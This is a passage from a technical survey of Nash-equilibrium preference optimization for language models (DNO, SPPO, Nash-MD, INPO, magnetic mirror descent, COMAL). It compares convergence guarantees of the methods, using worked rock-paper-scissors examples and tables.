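Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, or DNO, train the left side to match the right. They pass both through the logistic function σ and minimize the cross-entropy between the results. (Their η is the penalty strength, the inverse of the step size here.)

The learned policy provably stays close to the exact update. The expected squared total variation distance between the two is at most of order C·R²·log(|Π|/δ)/N, where N is the number of training pairs, |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, R is a bound on the log-ratios, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The coefficient C compares errors on the policies' responses with errors on the responses in the training data. It is large when the data lack responses that the new policy favours, which is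 a reason to sample from the current model. The theorem again assumes realizability.

An exact DNO update also always beats the policy it started from:

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + KL(π_{t+1}, π_t)/η

Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement. The term overstates the inequality, because a policy that beats its predecessor can still lose to an older one. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) identifies transitive preferences as the hidden assumption of self-play in general, since without transitivity, beating the latest opponent doesn't count as overall progress.

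The version of DNO that Rosset and colleagues actually train is simpler. The current model writes several answers, a stronger model adds one of its own, and an annotator model scores them all. Training keeps only pairs with a large gap in score and minimizes

−log σ(β [log(π(winner)/π_t(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π_t(loser))])

This is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), with the model from the previous iteration as the reference policy. DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

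The shortcut treats the target probability as 1, but the target can be at most σ(1), about 0.73, because two win probabilities differ by at most 1. Rosset and colleagues raise the target by multiplying the rewards and the penalty by the same constant, which leaves the exact update unchanged. With a constant of 10, a difference of 0.5 gives a target of 0.993. A larger constant weakens their error bound, so they also discard pairs with small differences.

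The contrastive loss discards the winner's margin, which the multiplicative weights update needs. Scoring each answer separately also brings back the single scores that the game was meant to avoid. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the method in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and conclude that the exact procedure's guarantees do not carry over to the practical one. The benchmark gains that both groups report are therefore better evidence for their training recipes than for their theorems.

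Wu and colleagues point out a further weakness of the pairwise loss. It constrains only the gap between the winning and losing responses, so training can reduce the loss by making both less likely, as long as the loser falls further. SPPO discourages this by giving each response its own target.

### Why the last policy can spiral outward

Even if every update were exact, the final policy could be worse than the first. Suppose the Nash policy π* gives every response some probability. No response can beat π*, and their average win rate against it, weighted by π*, is 1/2. Since all the weights are positive, every response must tie with π*. So π* also ties with π_t, and the identity for the multiplicative weights update becomes

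KL(π*, π_{t+1}) = KL(π*, π_t) + log Z_t − η/2

By Jensen's inequality, the last two terms together are never negative. The update never brings the policy closer to equilibrium in this measure, and moves it strictly further away unless the policy is already an equilibrium. The policy moves away by exactly the quantity that SPPO's loss leaves out.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the effect. The Nash policy plays each move a third of the time. Start from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for rock, paper and scissors, with η = 1. Against this policy, rock scores 0.5, paper 0.625 and scissors 0.375. The update multiplies the three probabilities by e^0.5, e^0.625 and e^0.375, and dividing by their sum gives (0.498, 0.282, 0.220). The divergence from equilibrium rises from 0.0566 to 0.0605. Further updates give:

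| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | KL(π*, π_t) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.0566 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.282 | 0.220 | 0.0605 | 0.139 |
| 2 | 0.481 | 0.323 | 0.196 | 0.0649 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.356 | 0.471 | 0.173 | 0.0814 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.216 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.0992 | 0.169 |
| 16 | 0.197 | 0.185 | 0.618 | 0.1659 | 0.217 |
| 24 | 0.685 | 0.145 | 0.170 | 0.2613 | 0.257 |

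The policy favours rock, then paper, then scissors, and after about 24 updates it favours rock again, more strongly than at the start. Exploitability rises overall, but dips when two different replies do almost equally well against the policy. Every policy beats the one before it, yet the policy after 24 updates loses to the one after 8 updates 58% of the time.

The average policy is much less exploitable than any of the individual policies it mixes. The 25 policies from the start through update 24 have exploitabilities between 0.092 and 0.257, but their mixture has an exploitability of only 0.021.

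A smaller step slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. Each update increases the divergence by roughly η²/2 times the variance of the win probabilities, so the first increase is about 100 times smaller with a step of 0.1 than with a step of 1. Each lap then takes about ten times as many updates, and the policy drifts outward about a tenth as far per lap.

The same problem arises in games other than rock-paper-scissors. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, note that mirror descent, the family to which multiplicative weights belongs, can cycle or behave chaotically even in simple constant-sum games. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes earlier proofs that multiplicative weights drifts to the boundary, where some moves have almost no probability, even when the equilibrium mixes all of them. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights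 Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that the same kind of drift occurs when players see only sampled moves. This drift is especially harmful for a language model, because training on its own samples cannot bring back a response that it no longer produces.

The last iterate fails to converge because of this particular update. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the last iterate of an "optimistic" variant, which counts the latest win probabilities twice when choosing the next policy, converges when a full-support equilibrium exists.

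### When one response beats all the others

The argument for the spiral applies only when the equilibrium mixes responses. If there is a strict Condorcet winner y*, the Nash policy always gives y*, and the last iterate converges if the step size is small enough.

Let δ be the smallest margin by which y* beats any other response, so that P(y* ≻ y) ≥ 1/2 + δ, and let p be the current probability of y*. In the identity, KL(π*, π_t) is now log(1/p), so each update raises log p by η P(y* ≻ π_t) − log Z_t. The first term is at least η/2 + ηδ(1 − p), because y* ties with itself and beats every other response by at least δ. The second term, log Z_t, exceeds its minimum of η/2 only if win probabilities vary. Their variance is at most 1 − p, so log Z_t is at most η/2 + 0.72η²(1 − p) for η ≤ 1. If η is no larger than δ, log p therefore rises by at least 0.28ηδ(1 − p). Since log p cannot exceed zero,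 these increases must shrink to zero, which requires p to approach 1.

If no two responses are exactly tied, a prompt without a Condorcet winner must have a preference cycle among its strongest responses. So with small steps, the last iterate can fail to converge only on prompts with such a cycle. A cycle among weaker responses may delay convergence but cannot prevent it.

The delay can be long even without a cycle. In the five-person colour example, blue beats red and green by 3 votes to 2, and red beats green by 5 to 0. Starting from equal probabilities, red beats the policy 63% of the time and blue 57%, so the first update favours red. This happens because the first round of self-play rewards each response according to its Borda score against the starting policy, as a reward model fitted to that policy's samples would. Blue starts to catch up only when green's share falls below 20%. With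 η = 0.1, blue overtakes red after about 50 updates and reaches 90% after nearly 300. A run that stops early therefore delivers red, the Borda winner, even if a theorem guarantees convergence to blue in the limit.

Convergence is even slower when there is a near-tie. Once y* dominates, each update divides a rival's odds against it by at least e^(ηδ). If the closest rival loses by a margin of δ = 0.02 and η is also 0.02, reducing its odds tenfold takes about 5,800 updates. Larger steps may work well, but this proof doesn't cover them.

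Swamy and colleagues show that a clear winner also improves the guarantee for the average, whose error then falls roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T. Their condition for a clear winner is stricter than having a Condorcet winner, because no other response may beat a rival by more than the winner beats every other response. The colour example fails this condition because red beats green unanimously.

### The cost of using the average

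Nobody releases the policy these theorems describe, because using it means keeping every checkpoint. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 checkpoints would take up 16 terabytes, and a server would need quick access to any of them. Rosset and colleagues call deploying the mixture unrealistic. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) object that it requires serving all the models simultaneously, and say they know of no one who has done it.

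Swamy and colleagues observe that in theory a single policy can always replace the mixture, because a weighted average of policies is itself a policy. This holds if the set of allowed policies is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The policies that one network can represent generally don't form a convex set.

Averaging the checkpoints' parameters does not generally produce the average of their policies, even in the simplest case, where the parameters are the logits themselves. Averaging logits averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers, and one checkpoint gives the first answer 99% of the time while another gives it 50% of the time. Mixing the policies gives that answer 74.5% of the time, but averaging the logits gives it 91% of the time. In a deep network, the parameters affect the probabilities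 through many nonlinear layers, so there is no general formula for the policy that averaging them produces.

Averaging the checkpoints' next-word probabilities doesn't work either. If one checkpoint always answers "New York" and another always answers "Los Angeles", a word-by-word average might begin with "New" and continue with "Angeles". To match the mixture exactly, the average has to weight each checkpoint by how likely it was to have written the text so far, which means running all of them. A laboratory could instead train one model to imitate samples from the mixture, but this requires another training run and the imitation could add errors.

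The practical versions of SPO and DNO return a single checkpoint rather than the average, choosing the one that does best on validation data. The same mismatch appears in newer theory. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines its duality gap for averaged policies, although its algorithm returns the last policy. Selecting a checkpoint can avoid the worst points of a cycle, but it cannot recover the benefit of mixing policies. In the rock-paper-scissors run, the least exploitable of the 25 policies is still more than four times as exploitable as their average.

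## Theorems about the final policy in the regularized game

When preferences form a cycle, multiplicative weights spirals outward, but a KL penalty can stop this. With the penalty, the last policy of several algorithms, and not only the average, provably converges to an equilibrium of the regularized game, denoted π* below.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues built Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent) by changing one thing about multiplicative weights. Before each update, the algorithm blends the current policy with the reference policy:

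π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ)

This geometric mixture averages the logarithms of the two probabilities, with weight ητ on the reference. The algorithm then takes an ordinary multiplicative weights step, but it starts from the mixture and also uses the mixture as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t^μ))

Equivalently, π_{t+1} maximizes η P(π ≻ π_t^μ) − KL(π, π_t^μ). With τ = 0 the mixture is just π_t, and the spiral returns.

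The main theorem says that, as long as ητ is at most 1, every update satisfies

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π_t) + 2η²

The proof has two steps. Taking logarithms in the definition of the mixture and averaging over the responses of π* gives, after one use of Jensen's inequality,

KL(π*, π_t^μ) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π_t) + ητ [KL(π*, μ) − KL(π_t^μ, μ)]

The multiplicative weights step then changes the divergence by a limited amount:

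KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*, π_t^μ) + η [1/2 − P(π* ≻ π_t^μ)] + 2η²

Adding the two lines combines the brackets into η [1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ π_t^μ)], where P_τ is the payoff of the regularized game. An equilibrium policy gets at least 1/2 against any opponent in that game, so this term is never positive, and dropping it leaves the recursion. The opponent has to be the mixture because the first step leaves a KL term for the mixture, and only a match against the mixture gives the win probability that combines with that term.

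The contraction comes entirely from the factor 1 − ητ, and so from the blending. The win probabilities contribute the 2η², which pushes the bound up. To make the second effect fade, Munos and colleagues shrink the step size as η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)). The first update then has ητ = 1, which erases the starting policy and leaves a divergence of at most 2/τ². If the divergence is at most 8/(τ²(t+1)) after t updates, the recursion gives

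t/(t+2) · 8/(τ²(t+1)) + 8/(τ²(t+2)²) ≤ 8/(τ²(t+2))

so by induction KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)).

A single update in rock-paper-scissors shows both effects. The reference policy is uniform, η = 1, τ = 0.1, and the starting policy is again (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), where the divergence from equilibrium is 0.0566. Blending in 10% of the reference gives (0.483, 0.259, 0.259) and lowers the divergence to 0.0457. Against this mixture, rock scores 0.5, paper 0.612 and scissors 0.388, so the multiplicative weights step moves the policy to (0.481, 0.288, 0.231) and raises the divergence to 0.0489. Without the penalty, the same update raised it to 0.0605.

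The example is favorable because the uniform reference policy is itself the equilibrium, so the blending pulls directly towards it. The step size also matters. With τ = 0.01 and η still 1, the pull is too weak and the divergence rises to 0.0593.

### How many updates the bound requires

At τ = 0.1 the bound is 800/(T+1), so guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 8,000 exact updates. At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues chose for their training runs, the same guarantee takes 1.25 million.

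The reference policy is at most 1/(2τ) from the equilibrium π*, because the penalty on π* cannot exceed its gain in win probability. At τ = 0.1 this bound is 5, and the theorem guarantees a smaller distance only after about 160 updates.

Part of the required number of updates comes from a loose bound in the proof. Bounding log Z_t with Hoeffding's lemma, as in the analysis of the average, replaces 2η² with η²/8. The same induction then gives a bound of 1/(2τ²(T+1)), so 500 updates are enough at τ = 0.1. This bound still scales as 1/τ², so halving τ quadruples the number of updates needed.

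The shrinking step size is more than a convenience for the proof. With a fixed η, Nash-MD can only come to rest at a policy that satisfies

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π^μ)/τ)

Here π^μ is the mixture of π and μ, whereas the equilibrium condition uses π itself. Substituting this formula into the definition of the mixture shows that the mixture is the equilibrium for a slightly stronger penalty, τ/(1 − ητ), and that π is the best regularized reply to the mixture. The two conditions agree only in the limit of small steps or in special cases such as rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference.

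The same bias affects the fixed point of Nash-MD-PG, the version for neural networks, which replaces the exact update with a gradient step. Nash-MD-PG uses a fixed mixing weight β, tuned separately from τ, so β takes the place of ητ in the bias. With τ = 0.008 and β = 0.25, the mixture settles at the equilibrium for a penalty of 0.0107.

Sampling from the mixture is harder, because a language model writes one token at a time and computing the mixture's normalizing constant would mean summing over every possible response. Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' next-token logits, which yields a different distribution. Suppose both models begin with A or B equally often. After A they agree on the rest, but after B one model continues with b1 90% of the time and b2 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the true geometric mixture begins with A 62.5% of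 the time, because it gives less probability to the branch where the models disagree. The token-by-token version begins with A half the time. Munos and colleagues left the effect of this difference to future work.

### Mirror descent against the current policy

Ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game avoids the problem by sampling opponents from the current policy. Its update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

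The mixture still appears as the starting point, but a training loss can handle that part using known probabilities, without drawing samples from the mixture. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the change of opponent hardly matters:

| One update from (0.500, 0.250, 0.250), τ = 0.1 | Rock | Paper | Scissors | KL(π*, π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, no penalty, η = 1 | 0.498 | 0.282 | 0.220 | 0.0605 |
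| Nash-MD, η = 1 | 0.481 | 0.288 | 0.231 | 0.0489 |
| Mirror descent, η = 1 | 0.481 | 0.292 | 0.227 | 0.0497 |
| Mirror descent, η = 10 | 0.209 | 0.731 | 0.060 | 0.4652 |

In the last row, ητ = 1, so the starting point no longer depends on the current policy and the update goes all the way to the best regularized reply. This greedy form of self-play overshoots badly.

Munos and colleagues did not expect self-play to converge in the last iterate, even without a neural network. For exact mirror descent with suitable steps, it does. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, prove that

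KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 32C²/(τ²(T+1)), where C = max(Bτ, 1)

and B is a bound on |log(π(y)/μ(y))| for the policies that training passes through. Zhang and colleagues assume such a bound, but exact updates that start from μ satisfy it automatically with B = 1/τ. Each update shrinks the gap between two responses' log-ratios by the factor 1 − ητ and then adds at most η, so a gap that starts at zero never exceeds 1/τ. That makes C equal to 1, and the guarantee is the original Nash-MD bound with a constant four times as large. Munos and colleagues had presented it as an advantage of Nash-MD that its rate does not depend on the probability of the rarest response, unlike the rate then known for a multi-turn version of mirror descent. By this argument, single-turn mirror descent has the same advantage.

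### Magnetic mirror descent

A stronger result was already available from work on games such as poker. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, study an update with two separate pulls. For a preference game it maximizes

P(π ≻ π_t) − τ KL(π, μ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

The last term keeps each step small, and the middle term pulls the policy towards a fixed "magnet", here the reference policy. Sokota and colleagues call the method magnetic mirror descent. It is the same algorithm as ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game with step size η/(1+ητ), as comparing the exponents in the two closed forms shows.

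Their theorem requires η ≤ τ/L², where L limits how fast the payoffs can change as the policies change. For win probabilities, L = 1 is always large enough, so the condition becomes η ≤ τ. Each update then divides the upper bound on the divergence by 1 + ητ. This is linear convergence, so each further digit of accuracy takes the same number of updates. With η = τ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.01, and reducing the divergence from its worst starting value of 5 to 0.1 takes about 400 updates. Reaching 0.01 takes about 230 more, whereas under the Nash-MD bound it would take ten times as many updates as reaching 0.1.

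The step size can stay fixed because the error shrinks as the policy settles, rather than staying at a constant 2η². The error comes from using win probabilities against π_t instead of π_{t+1}, and the two KL terms offset it when η is small enough. The magnet is essential because without it, and with squared distance in place of KL, the method becomes gradient descent-ascent, which cycles or diverges at any step size.

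The rate also depends on how cyclic the preferences are. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, analyse a variant in which the opponent first replies to the current policy and the policy then updates against that reply. Their rate uses c, the distance in win probability from the preferences to the nearest set that could be explained by giving each response a single score, instead of the largest win margin. The guaranteed divergence shrinks by a factor of 1 + (τ/c)² per update. In rock-paper-scissors c is 1/2, so the factor is 1.04 at τ = 0.1. In the game with three types of annotator c is 1/6, and the factor is 1.36. Setting the step size to reach this rate requires knowing c, which is hard to compute when there are many responses.

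Koriyama and Liang also prove that the pull towards the current policy is unnecessary when τ is larger than c. When τ is smaller than c, they know of no way to get linear convergence in general without the pull. The overshoot in rock-paper-scissors, where τ = 0.1 and c = 0.5, is an example of what can go wrong.

### Online IPO

All these updates adjust the probability of every response at once. Training needs a loss that uses sampled pairs instead, and one such loss came from a method that had nothing to do with games. Identity policy optimization (IPO) works on a fixed dataset of comparisons. If ν is the policy that produced the data, IPO looks for the policy that maximizes P(π ≻ ν) − τ KL(π, μ). The solution is π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ ν)/τ), so for any two responses

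log(π(y)/μ(y)) − log(π(y')/μ(y')) = [P(y ≻ ν) − P(y' ≻ ν)]/τ

The win probabilities on the right are unknown. IPO therefore uses the constant 1/(2τ) as the target for whichever response won the comparison, and minimizes the average of

[log(π(winner)/μ(winner)) − log(π(loser)/μ(loser)) − 1/(2τ)]²

Because y' is drawn at random from ν, the verdicts on y average to exactly y's win probability against ν, though a single verdict is a poor estimate of it. When the square is expanded, the verdict appears only in a term that is linear in the log-ratios, where only its average matters. The loss therefore has the same minimizer as one that uses the true win probabilities.

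Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, changed only the source of the pairs. In online IPO, both responses come from the current policy, and the gradient ignores the fact that changing the policy would also change the samples. Training can then stop only where ν = π, which gives

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

This is the equation for the regularized equilibrium, so a loss designed for fixed data has the Nash policy as its only resting point.

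The gradients agree as well. Write g(y) for log(π(y)/μ(y)), and let v be 1 if y beats y' and 0 otherwise. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

−(2/τ) [v − 1/2 − τ(g(y) − g(y'))] [∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y')]

Swapping y and y' flips the sign of both brackets and leaves the product unchanged, so the two halves of the second bracket contribute equally on average. Also, ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own samples, which removes every term in the first bracket that doesn't depend on y. What remains is

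−(4/τ) E[(P(y ≻ π) − τ g(y)) ∇log π(y)]

The expectation is the gradient of a player's payoff in the regularized game against an opponent held fixed at the current policy. Gradient descent on the online IPO loss is therefore, on average, the same as self-play by gradient ascent. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the two also match for each sampled pair if self-play uses the difference between the two responses to reduce noise.

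Having the right resting point does not guarantee that training reaches it, and the original analysis of online IPO gave no rate of convergence. Calandriello and colleagues show that replacing the IPO loss with the DPO loss changes the resting point. When preferences fit Bradley-Terry, online DPO can rest at the ordinary RLHF solution. In the earlier example of a 60/40 split with τ = 0.1, online IPO therefore settles at 73% for the favourite and online DPO at 98%.

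Calandriello and colleagues also propose IPO-MD, which draws its pairs from the geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, the same mixture Nash-MD uses as its opponent. A mixing weight of 0 gives online IPO, and a weight of 1 gives IPO on data from the reference policy. For weights between 0 and 1, IPO-MD's fixed point has the same bias as Nash-MD-PG's.

### INPO and its two guarantees

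Online IPO pulls the policy towards the reference but has no explicit pull towards the current policy. INPO, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, includes both. They start from the mirror descent update and, as in DNO, compare two responses to cancel the normalizing constant. Define

h(y, y') = log(π(y)/π(y')) − ητ log(μ(y)/μ(y')) − (1 − ητ) log(π_t(y)/π_t(y'))

The exact update is the only policy for which h(y, y') = η [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)] on every pair. By the same averaging argument as in IPO, training can replace the right side with a constant and minimize the average of

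[h(winner, loser) − η/2]²

(Zhang and colleagues write η for the inverse of the step size, so their formula has 1/(2η).)

INPO's loss needs only one preference judgment per pair of responses, whereas SPPO's win-rate estimates for K responses require a number of comparisons that grows with K². The minimizer of INPO's loss is still the exact mirror descent update, which is not true of DNO's contrastive shortcut.

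The equivalence holds only if both responses are independent samples from π_t. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues sample eight responses, run a tournament of eleven comparisons, and train on the best and worst responses as the winner and loser. This selection probably gives a clearer training signal, but the averaging argument no longer applies because the loser is not a random draw from the current policy.

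INPO comes with two theorems, which use different step sizes:

- For the average of all policies, the duality gap in the regularized game falls as 1/√T, with a fixed step size proportional to 1/√T.
- For the last policy, the bound of 32C²/(τ²(T+1)) given above holds, with step sizes that shrink as 2/(τ(t+2)).

Zhang and colleagues cite the second theorem as their reason for releasing the final model. Both theorems assume exact mirror descent with known win probabilities, and neither covers the loss on a finite set of comparisons. The experiments run for only three iterations, after which the last-iterate bound is 6.4/τ² at best. The reference policy is already within 1/(2τ), which is a tighter bound for any τ below 12.8.

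Finite samples can make a large difference. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, construct a game in which INPO with n pairs per iteration stays a constant distance from equilibrium, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

4n(T+1) ≤ δ exp(1/(4τ))

At τ = 0.1 this condition rules out nothing. At τ = 0.008 and δ = 0.1, it allows more than 900 billion pairs to pass without progress. The exact update raises the probability of a good response however rare it is, but a sampled update has no data on responses the policy never produces. This is a worst case, and a reference policy that already gives good answers fairly often should do much better.

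### Other penalties

Nash-MD's mixture works only with the penalty KL(π, μ), often called reverse KL, because only then does the pull towards μ turn into an average of logarithms. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, allow other penalties by adding one directly to SPPO's squared loss:

[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]² + λ R(π, μ)

The first part is averaged over samples from π_t, and R can be any suitable measure of distance from the reference policy. The proof applies the theorem of Sokota and colleagues, with R as the magnet term, to show that the last iterate converges to the equilibrium of the game with penalty τR under two conditions.

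The first condition is η ≤ τ, so steps must be small when the penalty is weak. With SPPO's η of about 1,000, τ would have to be at least 1,000, and the equilibrium would be almost indistinguishable from the reference policy. In the update that the proof uses, η also multiplies the penalty, so the coefficient λ in the loss corresponds to 2ητ. Raising η while keeping λ fixed therefore weakens the penalty in the game being solved.

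The second condition is that R must curve at least as strongly as negative entropy, Σ π(y) log π(y). Reverse KL meets this condition exactly, but forward KL, KL(μ, π), does not. Forward KL's curvature in the probability of a response is μ(y)/π(y)², compared with 1/π(y) for negative entropy, so it curves too little wherever the policy has raised several responses above their reference probabilities. A sum of the two meets the condition, because adding forward KL can only increase the curvature. Tang and colleagues use this sum to keep the guarantee while gaining the practical effects of forward KL.

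The guarantee still applies to exact updates. To extend it to the loss, Tang and colleagues assume that samples from π_t are a good approximation to samples from the policy being trained. The approximation becomes less accurate as the policy moves further from π_t during an iteration.

### The cost of regularization

Convergence to π* does not guarantee convergence to a Nash policy of the original game. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses magnetic mirror descent to train agents for games with hidden information, notes that exploitability never falls to zero with a fixed magnet. Exceptions exist, such as rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, but some bias generally remains however long training runs.

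The last step in the proof of Nash-MD also limits this bias. Since π* gets at least 1/2 in the regularized game against any rival π', moving the penalties to the other side gives

P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 − τ [KL(π', μ) − KL(π*, μ)]

So π* never loses to a rival that stays as close to the reference policy as it does. It can lose to rivals that move further away, but by at most τ times the extra divergence. For a developer who trusts the preference model only near the reference policy, π* may be a better goal than the original equilibrium.

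The strongest opponent in the original game can always be a single response y, whose divergence from the reference is log(1/μ(y)). Therefore

exploitability(π*) ≤ τ max over y of log(1/μ(y))

In the game with three types of annotator and τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.110 and the actual exploitability is 0.018. The bound is much weaker for a language model. For the 100-token answer in the analysis of the average, log(1/μ(y)) is 100. At τ = 0.008, the bound on the loss margin against that answer is 0.8, which is uninformative because no margin can exceed 0.5. Guaranteeing a margin of at most 0.05 would require τ = 0.0005, at which the original Nash-MD bound on the divergence from π* takes 320 million updates to fall to 0.1.

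Even a divergence of 0.1 is a loose standard. By Pinsker's inequality, win probabilities can then differ from those of π* by up to √(0.1/2), or about 0.22. Adding this error to the bias gives, for Nash-MD's last policy,

exploitability(π_T) ≤ τK + 2/(τ√(T+1)), where K = max over y of log(1/μ(y))

A smaller τ reduces the first term and increases the second. With the best choice of τ, the sum falls only as T^(−1/4). For three responses and a uniform reference, guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.05 in the original game takes about 12 million updates. Magnetic mirror descent needs about 13,000 because it converges at a linear rate. Plain multiplicative weights, which uses no penalty, needs 220 updates for its average policy to meet the same guarantee.

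## Theorems about the final policy in the original game, and faster rates

A KL penalty stops the spiral, but training then settles at the equilibrium of a game that also rewards staying near the reference policy. One way to remove this bias is to move the reference policy each time training settles. Another is to weaken or drop the penalty and prevent the spiral by updating against a forecast of the next policy.

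### Moving the reference policy

COMAL, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, solves a series of regularized games. The first game uses the starting model as its reference policy, and each later game uses the previous game's solution. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same scheme and solves each game with magnetic mirror descent.

If π_t is the reference policy in round t, the equilibrium formula gives the next one as

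π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/τ)

Let π* now stand for a Nash policy of the original game. Taking logarithms of this formula, averaging once over the responses of π* and once over those of π_{t+1}, and subtracting gives

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) = KL(π*, π_t) − KL(π_{t+1}, π_t) − [P(π* ≻ π_{t+1}) − 1/2]/τ

A Nash policy wins at least half the time, so neither subtracted term is negative. The divergence from π* therefore never rises, for any τ. The total reduction cannot exceed the initial divergence, so the distance moved per round, KL(π_{t+1}, π_t), shrinks to zero.

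The sequence can converge only to a policy whose responses all win equally often against it, and so tie with it. This policy is an equilibrium only if it is also unbeaten by the responses whose probability has fallen to zero. Liu and colleagues show that there are no such responses by assuming a full-support equilibrium, a Nash policy that gives every response some probability. If a response's probability fell to zero, the divergence from that Nash policy would become infinite, but the divergence never rises. Every response therefore keeps some probability and ties with the limit, so the limit is a Nash policy. The divergence from this limit cannot rise either, so the sequence cannot move away from it again.

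Liu and colleagues constructed a cycle in which b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. The Nash policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. With their starting policy and τ = 0.1, solving each regularized game exactly gives:

| Round | a | b | c | KL(π*, π_t) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.1220 | 0.140 |
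| 1 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.445 | 0.0211 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.359 | 0.239 | 0.402 | 0.0042 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.380 | 0.258 | 0.362 | 0.0008 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.370 | 0.274 | 0.356 | 0.0001 | 0.006 |

A method with a fixed reference policy, such as INPO, would stop at round 1, where c beats the policy 52.9% of the time. Each later round divides the divergence by about five. Exploitability falls less evenly because the policy still circles the equilibrium as it gets closer. The penalty can stay constant throughout. A larger τ makes each game easier to solve but reduces the progress made per round. With τ = 1, each round near the equilibrium would cut the divergence by only about 4%.

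The full-support assumption fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner, but the method still converges. If the winner beats every other response by at least δ, the identity shows that each round raises the log of the winner's probability by at least δ(1 − p)/τ, where p is that probability after the round. So p approaches 1, as it does under multiplicative weights, but here without any limit on the step size.

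Neither paper gives a rate for the last policy in the original game, but the average policy over T rounds does have one. The identity holds for any policy in place of π*, and summing it over the rounds bounds the average policy's exploitability by τK/T, where K is again the largest value of log(1/μ(y)). This bound requires no assumption about the equilibrium.

### How well each game must be solved

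Each round requires many updates. Liu and colleagues prove that mirror descent with a step size η of at most τ/(τ² + 0.5) multiplies the bound on the divergence from the regularized equilibrium by 1 − ητ/2 per update. At τ = 0.1 and the largest allowed step size, reducing the bound a hundredfold takes about 470 updates, so four rounds at that accuracy would take nearly 1,900.

In practice it is hard to tell when a language model has reached a regularized equilibrium, so MPO moves the reference policy after a fixed number of inner updates. Wang and colleagues present a theorem that this version also converges to the original equilibrium. They say that the interval between moves must be sufficiently large, but not how large. The theorem cannot hold for every interval, because if the reference policy moves after every update, it always equals the current policy, and magnetic mirror descent reduces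 to multiplicative weights, which spirals outward. In a linear approximation near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors with η = τ = 0.1, the policy still spirals outward with 17 or fewer inner updates between moves and closes in with 18 or more.

Their language-model implementation departs further from the theorem. To keep only one extra model in memory, Wang and colleagues use the same frozen copy as both reference policy and opponent, and replace it at fixed intervals. The inner updates then head towards

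π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_ref)/τ)

This is a multiplicative weights step of size 1/τ, and stopping the inner updates early only makes the step smaller. Even an exact version of this procedure would spiral outward on a preference cycle. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't explain how well the trained models perform.

### What the extra half-step corrects

The moving-reference rule is a multiplicative weights step of size η = 1/τ, except that it uses win probabilities against the new policy instead of the current one. Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each multiplicative weights update multiplies the divergence by about 1 + η²/12, while each moving-reference update divides it by the same number.

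Multiplicative weights favors responses that beat the current opponent, but in self-play the opponent changes with each update. The method therefore uses information that is one update out of date, and it overshoots. Using the new policy as the opponent would remove the delay, but that policy isn't known until the update has been computed, so look-ahead methods use an estimate of it.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, obtain the estimate by taking a trial step:

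π_{t+1/2}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t+1/2}))

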